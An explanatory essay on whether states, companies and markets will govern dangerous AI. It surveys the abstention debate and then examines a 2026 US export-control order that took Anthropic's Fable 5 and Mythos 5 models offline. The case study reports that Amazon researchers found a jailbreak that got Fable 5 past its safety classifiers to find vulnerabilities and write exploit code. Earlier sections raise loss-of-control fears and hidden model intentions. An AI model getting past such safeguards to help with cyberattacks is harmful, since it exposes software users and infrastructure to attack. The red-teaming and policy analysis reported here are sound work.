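# Whether governments, companies and markets will control dangerous AI anyway, and whether not building it is a real option

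## The argument that AI will be governed whether or not anyone abstains

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models that write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones are called frontier models. Some of the companies say they are working towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all kinds of intellectual work. Some people worry mostly about misuse, for instance by someone who wants to make a pathogen or break into a power grid. Others fear loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot correct or stop it.

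Abstention means deciding not to build a technology at all. A single developer, a single state or everyone can abstain. A moratorium is more limited. It halts one kind of development, by agreement or by law, for a set time or until certain conditions are met. Many people reject both because they expect governments, companies and markets to control dangerous AI anyway, which would make refusing to build it neither necessary nor realistic. How reasonable that expectation is depends a good deal on when in a model's life anyone intervenes.

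### Training, release and use

A frontier model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts these numbers while the model processes vast amounts of text, code and images. The early adjustments make the model better at predicting what comes next, and later ones make it better at giving answers that people rate highly and finishing the tasks that developers set. Training occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

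Engineers choose the data and the training method, but they do not write the model's behaviour themselves. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, the technique behind these models, emphasises this in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). He points out that what a model learns is so complex and opaque that hidden intentions are hard to detect or rule out. Developers therefore discover much of what a model can do by testing it after they have built it.

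Release comes next, when people outside the company get access. Usually the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an app or a programming interface, so it can monitor how customers use the model, fix faults and withdraw it. Some developers publish the weights instead. Anyone with enough hardware can then run this open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it, nor can anyone else. Bengio notes that developers cannot fix a flaw in such a model after release, and that fine-tuning it (training it a little further for a new purpose) is cheap and does not need the best chips.

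Once an AI model is built, putting it to use takes longer than the headlines suggest. In slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan distinguishes between the language model, a product such as an AI code editor, early adoption of that product, and the later stage when people adapt their habits to it. He stresses that the gap between a model and a useful product is large.

A rule can apply at any of these stages. At training, a state can require a licence for very large runs, or restrict access to chips through an export control, which is a legal power to require a government licence before goods, software or technology reach foreign persons or countries. At release, it can demand tests or approval. Sometimes developers need that approval in practice even though no law requires it, which is called de facto licensing. Companies also bind themselves at the first two stages through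 safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Much older laws on fraud, medical devices, lending and product liability apply to use.

Only a limit on training keeps a dangerous model from existing. A rule about public release would come too late, because a developer can run a model internally long before any customer sees it. One of Bengio's main fears is that an AI as good as the best human AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies, possibly all within one corporation, and speed up the development of its own successors.

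### Four premises and two conclusions

People who expect AI to end up under control rarely spell out the whole argument. Step by step, it goes like this, four premises and then what people conclude from them:

1. Advanced AI brings wealth and power to those who have it.
2. States, companies and markets therefore have strong reason to watch it closely.
3. They have the means to restrain whatever is dangerous.
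4. They will use those means.
5. So developers will build advanced AI under the control of these actors, and abstention is not a real option.

"Markets" here means investors, insurers and customers, who can refuse their money, their cover or their business.

Saying that abstention is "not a real option" can mean that it is unnecessary, because governments, companies and markets will control dangerous AI anyway, or that it is impossible, because somebody will build dangerous AI regardless. People switch between these two claims, which need quite different support.

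The argument shows that abstention is unnecessary only if governments, companies and markets have a reason to watch AI, the means to control it and the will to do so. These conditions must also be stronger than the list states. They must act before the damage becomes irreversible, and they must restrain AI on behalf of the people it could hurt. A government that follows AI closely because it wants the best cyberweapons has a strong reason to watch, as premise 2 says, but that gives no one else a reason to feel safer.

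The argument that abstention is impossible does not need the premises about means and will. It needs only the first premise, that AI brings wealth and power, and one missing from the list, that no one can make all the others stop. If both are true, each developer who holds back gives up its place to a rival. A single company can still abstain, but the claim is that its doing so changes nothing. The prospect of wealth and power also gives a state reason both to watch AI and to develop it quickly.

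The two conclusions are also hard to reconcile. If governments can govern AI closely, it is not obvious why they could not forbid it, and supporters of a ban make this argument. Both conclusions can hold if states can regulate how people use AI but cannot prevent everyone everywhere from building it. That may well be true, but then control would start only once a model exists, and people who fear loss of control wanted it to start earlier.

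### Joy, Kurzweil and the survey of 2015

The debate over abstaining from dangerous technology predates frontier models. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published an article in *Wired* about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He thought all three could produce things that copy themselves, so the effects of one accident or malicious act might spread without limit. The only realistic course he saw was relinquishment, meaning limits on developing technologies that are too dangerous and even on pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He took biological weapons as his model, since the United States unilaterally gave up developing them and an international convention followed in 1972. Joy admitted that his own proposal was harder because companies were developing the new technologies for profit, whereas nuclear and biological weapons came out of government laboratories.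 Checking compliance would require inspection on an unprecedented scale, which would intrude on privacy and trade secrets.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had helped alert Joy to these dangers and often defended him against people who called the scenarios far-fetched, but he disliked Joy's remedy. Kurzweil (2000) argued in *Promise + Peril* that abandoning whole fields would deny treatment to the sick and would be "economic suicide" for any person, company or nation that tried it. It would also push the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. He accepted what he called fine-grained relinquishment. Nanotechnologists, for example, could agree not to build devices able to replicate in a natural environment and continue their other work. Regulators, defensive technology and computer-assisted police surveillance would handle the remaining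 dangers.

Kurzweil's test case was the computer virus, a new self-replicating thing that people had feared would destroy the networks it lived in. The defences had largely worked. To the objection that computer viruses do not kill anyone, he replied that this helped his case, because society's response to something lethal would be "vastly more intense". His answer is clever, but it skips over how those defences were developed. Programmers learned from many small attacks, each of which left the world intact and able to prepare for the next. A danger that allows no such practice is a different problem, even if the response to it is more intense.

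Others argued that development could not be stopped. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), Max More replied to Joy that no one could stop every company, government and hidden group, and that trying to would produce a "frightening dystopia". In remarks reproduced in the Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003), Kurzweil said these technologies "cannot be stopped" and called the situation a race without an alternative. He also said that defensive technology would grow along with the dangers. The two views were compatible because he never thought control meant stopping the builders.

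In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed proposals for handling the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. Under "regulate research" they included review boards like those that oversee medical studies, a federal board with power to forbid projects that endanger human survival, and a treaty obliging states to restrict research once experts agreed there was reasonable concern. They also listed many difficulties. Legislation lags behind technology, interest groups lobby, and rules on AI applications would probably not reach basic research. One uncooperative country could spoil a global agreement, and AGI is easier to hide than a nuclear programme. Companies race as well as countries, each reasoning that if it does not take a given risk, somebody else will. Sotala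 and Yampolskiy were still "generally supportive" of regulation, partly because states have brought many technologies under international rules and partly because they thought an arms race would be one of the worst outcomes, but they could not say which form of regulation would work best.

Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that "relinquish technology" was not a viable class of proposals. They argued that relinquishment has the same problems as regulation, but to a greater extent, and that nobody has ever permanently given up a general, multi-use technology. The historical examples they found in the literature did not impress them. China gave up seafaring in the 1400s and Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s, but China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War. Western countries dropped the pesticide DDT and the ozone-destroying gases known as CFCs because reasonable alternatives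 existed, and AGI probably has none.

That verdict depends heavily on the words "for good". By this standard, abandoning a technology for two centuries counts as a failure, though someone worried about AI might be asking for a pause of only twenty years. The survey is therefore much weaker evidence against a moratorium than against permanent renunciation. If a ban faces the same obstacles as strict global regulation, only larger, then anyone who thinks such regulation is feasible has already granted a fair part of what a ban would need.

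### Will humanity rally?

The best-known recent version of the argument that abstaining is unnecessary comes from Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet. In a June 2025 podcast interview, Lex Fridman put the probability that advanced AI destroys civilisation at about 10% and asked for Pichai's estimate. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Pichai gave no number but said that if the probability is high, people everywhere will sooner or later be "aligned in making sure that's not the case", which will speed up progress against the danger. He called this a "self-modulating aspect" of the danger. PPC Land's *Google CEO addresses AI doom scenarios with self modulating safety theory* (2025) reported it as a theory of safety based on humanity's tendency to coordinate under threat.

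The transcript of Pichai's interview gives two conflicting versions of his sentence about whether the risk is high. In the body of the interview, he is quoted as saying he thinks "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", which is the version his critics quote. In the opening highlights, he is quoted as saying his optimism "doesn't mean" he thinks so. The argument is the same either way, because it concerns what people would do if the risk were high.

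Pichai describes a feedback loop in which danger rises, people notice, they agree to act, they act, and the danger falls. Such loops exist, but this one responds to the danger people perceive, and perception can trail the real danger by years. Bengio observes that legislation, regulatory bodies and treaties also take years, if not decades. Sotala and Yampolskiy reported the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that regulation might have to wait for an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that makes the possibility plain to everyone, and that full human-level AI might then arrive before anyone could negotiate a treaty. Joy warned in 2000 that a society that does the right thing only after trying everything else may lose the chance to do it. Pichai himself conceded that it is "very tough" to organise all of humanity the way one can organise a company, yet his optimism depends on doing so.

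*Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* offers a sharper reply. It is a page of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that no one should build superintelligence. They report that policymakers they meet in Washington tend to think the companies have their AIs under control, while people in the industry regularly tell them that regulation will fix the problem. They cite Pichai as an egregious example of the industry's view. An AI policy adviser told them that, as of June 2025, Congress mostly did not believe the companies when they said they were working on superintelligence. If all that is right, premise 4 fails because governments and companies both want somebody to restrain AI but leave it to each other.

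The evidence is anecdotal (some meetings, one adviser and one interview), and the page is a little unfair to Pichai, who also said in the same answer that one has to "work very, very hard" on the risks and did not simply pass the job to politicians. Still, the page describes a familiar pattern, and expecting a rescue can weaken the effort needed to bring it about. According to the page, no government had come close to a serious response as of August 2025, though what governments have done since then can count against that claim.

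### Normal technology and slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor make a much more detailed case that drastic measures are unnecessary. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but which people still kept under control. They expect the big economic effects to take decades, and they expect people and organisations to stay in control, with controlling AI becoming a growing part of many employees' work. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

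On this view, the process of adoption slows risky uses of AI. A hospital or a bank that wants to put AI in charge of something risky has to find or build a product, change its procedures and satisfy its regulators, and somebody can refuse at each step. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises the two as also arguing that markets can favour safety where people can trace harm back to the product, as in aviation and self-driving cars, but not where they cannot, as in social media. Some of this apparent market caution may come from regulation, even in self-driving cars. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* warns that without sufficient regulation and clear standards, the makers of autonomous vehicles "will cut corners" to reach the market quickly.

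They do not oppose AI law in general. A legal scholar reviewing the essay for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that they object to aggressive frontier-safety laws, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms like deepfakes.

Slow adoption protects against reckless use of AI by hospitals and banks, but does little about criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, because an attacker can cause harm without having to change how an organisation works. Against attackers they rely on resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and adapt. For computer networks, that means finding and patching weaknesses before attackers do, including in schools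 and power grids with almost no security staff. For biology, it means measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. They are wary of stopping companies from releasing models, because such restrictions burden firms that have harmed nobody in order to prevent harms that may not come, and are often imposed by executive order instead of ordinary legislation. The restrictions would also delay attackers only briefly, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months and AI, they argue, has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium.

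Bengio disagrees about the bottleneck. Very few companies can make the high-end chips that frontier training needs, and he thinks this might give governments a way to control it, perhaps even by requiring chips that run only code approved by a jointly chosen authority. He grants that the scheme would fail if training became much cheaper. The dispute is therefore partly a factual one about how long frontier training will keep needing rare hardware.

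In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan also say plainly that the American government is not good at what resilience requires, which is for Congress to legislate and spend and for agencies to work together. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both they and their opponents want, such as transparency and auditing. They think the means exist and that using them would be cheaper than extraordinary restrictions, but they are urging their use more than predicting it. This seriously weakens the argument that abstaining is unnecessary because AI will be governed anyway.

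How reassuring their argument is depends on whether a model can be dangerous before anyone adopts it. Slow adoption and decent institutions may be enough if it can't, but would come too late if it can, as Bengio fears. Their forecast is also for the median outcome and gives no probabilities, so someone worried about the worst tenth of outcomes could accept it and still be worried.

### Trying without expecting to succeed

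In a June 2026 column, published in The Irish Times as *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, the *Financial Times* economics commentator Martin Wolf argues that AI is definitely dangerous and that governments should certainly try to regulate it, but that they will probably fail. His explanation, taken from the historian Niall Ferguson, is that two races are happening at once, one among a few American companies and one between the United States and China. The US government leaves the companies alone largely because of China, so controlling them requires an agreement between the two countries. Wolf would like a kind of AI disarmament treaty.

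Wolf accepts that AI brings power but argues that this power is why nobody restrains it. His one hope is that people's fear might open room for regulation. Pichai describes the same mechanism, but Wolf has much less faith in it. A second column, the Financial Times' *It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake* (2026), offers no hope of global regulation of anything, because technology companies still act globally while states do not.

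Efforts to control AI may still be worthwhile despite this pessimism. Bengio partly agrees that the genie is out of the bottle, since most of the scientific principles behind human-level AI may already be known. But he says this doesn't mean competition alone should drive what happens next, and that even lowering the probability of a catastrophe would be a gain. Regulation that fails to stop AI could still delay it or prevent the worst harms.

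### Four questions for any case

Arguments this general tend to stall, because governments have controlled some technologies and failed to control others, so each side can always cite an example. It is more useful to look at particular cases in which someone had the chance to restrain AI, or something like it, and to ask the same four questions about each.

1. Did the actor see the danger in time? Watching closely is no use if the warning arrives with the damage. Il Foglio's *Everyone wants to control AI. But nobody really knows how* (2026) raises the possibility that weak rules will come into force only after a few firms have the market and the harm is done.
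2. Did it act? Companies, ministers and legislators have all expressed concern about AI. Premise 4 is about what they do, including when it costs them money or a lead over a rival.
3. Did it limit the building of AI, or only its release and use? Someone worried about fraud can be content with a rule on use. Someone worried about loss of control needs to know whether anyone touched training.
4. To whom does it answer? Accountability is the duty to give reasons to someone who can overrule, punish or remove the decision-maker. An actor may see the danger and stop it, and do both for its own ends.

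In the four premises, states, companies and markets restrain AI, but there is no mention of whom these actors answer to. Social Europe's *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* (2026) describes a "mutual capture" in which Washington's AI strategy ties the state to a handful of firms that answer to shareholders rather than citizens. In ordinary regulatory capture, an industry shapes the rules or regulators meant to restrain it, but here the government also depends on the industry. Wolf adds that a criminal chief executive can at least go to prison, and he asks what the equivalent would be for a company run by an AI program with no people in it.

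## The US order that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the United States government forced one of the most capable AI models off the market, three days after its release. It allowed the model to return on 1 July. People who expect governments to restrain dangerous AI can cite this case, because officials acted within days and against the wishes of a large American company. But the officials acted through a private letter under an export law, which has worried even people who want governments to have this power.

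### Mythos and the executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic reported that within a few weeks it had used the model to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Such findings can help attackers break into software as well as help defenders repair it, so Anthropic gave the model only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

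Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government. Early in 2026 the Department of Defense had designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label the department usually reserves for foreign adversaries. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) traces the designation to Anthropic's refusal to drop contract terms that limited the use of its models in mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. A federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, but the litigation continued into the summer.

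President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. He had turned down an earlier draft that gave the government 90 days to examine a new model, because he thought it would stifle innovation. According to the Brennan Center, the former White House AI czar David Sacks helped persuade him to wait, and dropped his opposition once the review period shrank to 30 days.

In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave several agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), 60 days to set up a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the NSA would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and help it select "trusted partners" who would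 get the model early. Section 3(c) states that the section does not authorise any mandatory licence or other clearance for developing or releasing new models.

The order's 30 days run up to the model's release to other trusted partners, and Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the text sets no limit on how long a model may then stay with those partners before the public gets it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the review would miss a lot if major developers declined to take part. It is also unclear what happens if the agencies still think the model is dangerous after the 30 days, though on paper the developer could go ahead with the release.

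### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. According to the launch announcement, Fable 5 had classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests and pass them to an older, weaker model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everyone but released Mythos 5, which lacked the cyberattack classifiers, only to the Glasswing partners. The classifiers were therefore the main thing keeping ordinary customers from using the model's hacking skills.

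Testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across a range of dangerous tasks, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a short trial. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower trick that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

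The government heard about Amazon's report. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official also said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

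The department did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did four days later. In the passage that News Times (2026) reprinted from Bloomberg, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that "until further notice" it needed an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. He gave no reason for this requirement. He also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. The Atlantic Council, relying on press reports, says Anthropic had as little as ninety minutes to comply. That evening Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans.

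### How an export rule switches off an online service

No physical goods were shipped abroad, so it takes several steps to explain how an export rule took a service offline inside the United States.

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exporting civilian technology that also has military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations.
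2. BIS usually publishes its rules. It can also write privately to a single company to tell it that a particular export now needs a licence. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It takes effect at once, without public comment, and BIS has often used such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
3. Under the regulations, a company can export something without sending it abroad. If it releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, BIS treats that as an export to the foreigner's home country, known as a deemed export. Citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreigners.
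4. Lutnick treated use of the model over the internet as an export or release. Every foreign user therefore needed a licence, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.
5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it could obey only by shutting everybody out.

Lutnick never told Anthropic to cut off Americans. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew the company could not comply without doing so, and that they wanted the model offline for everyone. If that is right, they used export law to recall an AI model, a power Congress has never explicitly given them.

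### Why lawyers dispute the fit

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 744.22 of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

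The main legal doubt is whether a customer who uses a model receives any technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* stresses that the customer sends a question and gets an answer, and never sees the weights, architecture or source code. BIS said in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, adds that BIS said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and that the cloud industry has relied on those opinions ever since. A bill to extend export controls to remote access was pending in Congress, which suggests that its supporters thought BIS lacked the power to control it.

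The government could reply that access to a model gives away the technology bit by bit through distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Alan Rozenshtein of the University of Minnesota offers another possible reply. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build an attack tool might qualify. But Lutnick restricted the models, not particular answers. Rozenshtein observes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that to justify a blanket ban on that basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which the two sides disagreed about.

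The letter also covered more countries than section 744.22. The section concerns the intelligence services of named states, but the letter applied to every foreigner, so a Canadian paralegal needed the same licence as a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the public record gives some factual basis for fearing misuse by foreign intelligence services, but say a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds is unprecedented.

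Rozenshtein calls the legal authority for the order plausible, while the *Harvard Law Review* essay calls it novel and uncertain. Both agree that the model's weights are the easiest thing to bring under export law. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so this best-supported reading of the law would have restricted the company's foreign staff but not its customers, and would not have taken Fable 5 offline.

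Nobody had settled these questions when the episode ended. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The government withdrew the order a week later.

### The models come back

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for supplying it to a list of named organisations, in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Reddie (2026) notes that the exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, stayed offline. Restoring the model with fewer safeguards first makes sense if the government cared mainly about who was using the model and trusted a list of approved organisations more than a classifier.

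Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations, but the licence requirement that had enforced this limit was gone. The limit now rested on a private understanding between Anthropic and the department that had just restricted its models. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic also agreed to coordinate with the government on future models and to report malicious activity.

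Anthropic gives its account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also interrupts more harmless programming work. It also promised to expand the government's early access to new models, assign staff to work alongside government testers, and provide a share of its computing power. These are large concessions for a problem that Anthropic considered trivial. When it tested other models on the same tasks, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model could write the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

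### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

By then two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June with what it called a limited preview, and said publicly that the government had requested it.

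The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, then examined GPT-5.6 further, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had approval to release the model, and it became public two days later. But in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the executive order barred mandatory licences.

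Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the June letter a "stark contradiction" of the order. The letter did contradict the order's policy, but hardly its wording, and the claim overstates what section 3(c) does. It says that section 3 does not authorise licensing, which leaves the Commerce Department free to use whatever powers it has under other laws.

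The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, infers that OpenAI agreed because it had watched what happened to Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave better evidence at a House hearing in July, when Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward voluntarily. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler said companies have learned that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if its developer strays from the path in the executive order. A voluntary review backed by that threat is de facto licensing. A writer well to the right of the Center for American Progress agrees. In Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he says the events of June proved he was right to call the executive order an involuntary approval regime when Trump signed it.

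Hardly anyone outside the government knows what developers would need approval for. The administration finished its framework for reviewing models by the beginning of August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* confirmed that the framework existed but gave no details. Officials briefed a handful of invited companies and told them that the text would stay private. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that people in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. OpenAI did submit its Astra model, and Altman called the process "productive". But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place.

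The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced a lawsuit in September to enforce the request. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that nearly everything of interest was blacked out. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to a few items, including the framework's text, the identity of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the scheme.

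On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes an index of 30 records totalling 60 pages, including a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. The government refused despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There may be good reasons to withhold the details of a test for hacking ability, since they could show attackers what to look for, but it is harder to see why the scheme's legal basis should be secret. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted in October that outsiders did not even know which models the scheme covered.

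### Whether anything limited training

The June letter required a licence to export or transfer two finished models. Anthropic could still use them internally with American staff, and the letter did not limit the training of new models. It came closest to slowing development when it unintentionally cut off Anthropic's foreign researchers from the models for two weeks. Rozenshtein warned that this might exclude some of the people who could fix the problem. On 26 June Lutnick exempted these researchers for Mythos 5.

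The executive order also gives the government no power to halt a model's development. Developers may ask the government to assess a model that is still under development, so officials could learn of a dangerous capability before release, but the order does not require a licence for development or release (Section 3(c)). The NSA's test measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very hard to control would not count as a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service sees this as a shift from AI safety, meaning giving systems human values, towards security against outside threats.

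The government still wanted this technology for itself. On 5 June Trump issued a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The official who told Axios that the model must stay locked down gave a reason that would expire in weeks, once the government had strengthened its defences. A short delay is sensible for a tool that can break into computers, because it lets defenders fix vulnerabilities first, but it does nothing about loss of control. In July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing frontier AI development, a request that goes well beyond the June order.

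The government also did not act especially early. Mythos Preview existed by April, and officials learned what it could do after Anthropic had built it. According to Anthropic, they had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. A report from Amazon finally prompted them to act.

### A last resort or a grudge

Officials blame Anthropic for the letter. Rozenshtein relates Sacks's account that a partner trusted by both sides demonstrated a serious jailbreak, the government asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. The Atlantic Council reports that a senior White House official told Politico the government had turned to export controls only as "a last resort", after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. Hours is a short time to try other options, but moving that fast might be justified if a tool for cyberattacks really was open to the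 public.

Several critics accept parts of the government's approach. The Center for American Progress, which is critical of this administration, says the action "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process based on technical facts. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the executive order has real promise because any mandatory system would need a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities.

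Critics say the danger was minor and question why the government targeted Anthropic. More than one hundred cybersecurity leaders wrote in an open letter that nothing about Fable 5 made it uniquely dangerous. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk had led some people to suspect the government was singling the company out, and that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining the threat publicly. Allies of the administration deny that the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic played any part in the order.

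The public evidence on the technical dispute favors Anthropic, though it comes from Anthropic itself. Its tests included other companies' models, so outsiders can repeat them, and the government has published no evidence to rebut them. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But the tests show only that this particular trick unlocked nothing special. A cautious official could reasonably worry that if someone found one way around the classifiers within three days, a worse one would follow. Anthropic replies that it had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin, and that Amazon's trick got only requests within that margin past them.

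The government's treatment of OpenAI is some evidence against the theory that it acted on a grudge against Anthropic. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, it also restrained OpenAI, with which it had no such feud. It did so far more gently, by asking, but OpenAI agreed, and the government says Anthropic had not. It is unclear from the sources why Lutnick acted, and there are no published criteria to check his decision against.

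### Whether the proposed limits would have changed the outcome

Congress had no part in the decision and could only ask about it afterwards. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked, among other things, what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability and who could decide to restore access. At the July hearing Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said that no such review had been needed. The Atlantic Council and the Center for American Progress have since proposed limits on such powers, and the events of June allow a rough test of each proposal.

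The Atlantic Council wants the government to publish its criteria for restricting a model, including the severity that justifies an emergency order, the notice a company gets and a way to appeal. On 12 June there were no criteria to publish, because the benchmark in the executive order was not due until August. If there had been criteria, the result would have depended on what they measured. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposes to score how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's trick would score very low for added capability. It might score higher on ease of use, since by the company's own account it came down to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.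 A scale that gave most weight to added capability would probably have kept Fable 5 online. The benefit of a published notice period is clearer, because even a few days could have let Anthropic train its new classifier, or at least start checking nationality, before it had to shut out all its customers.

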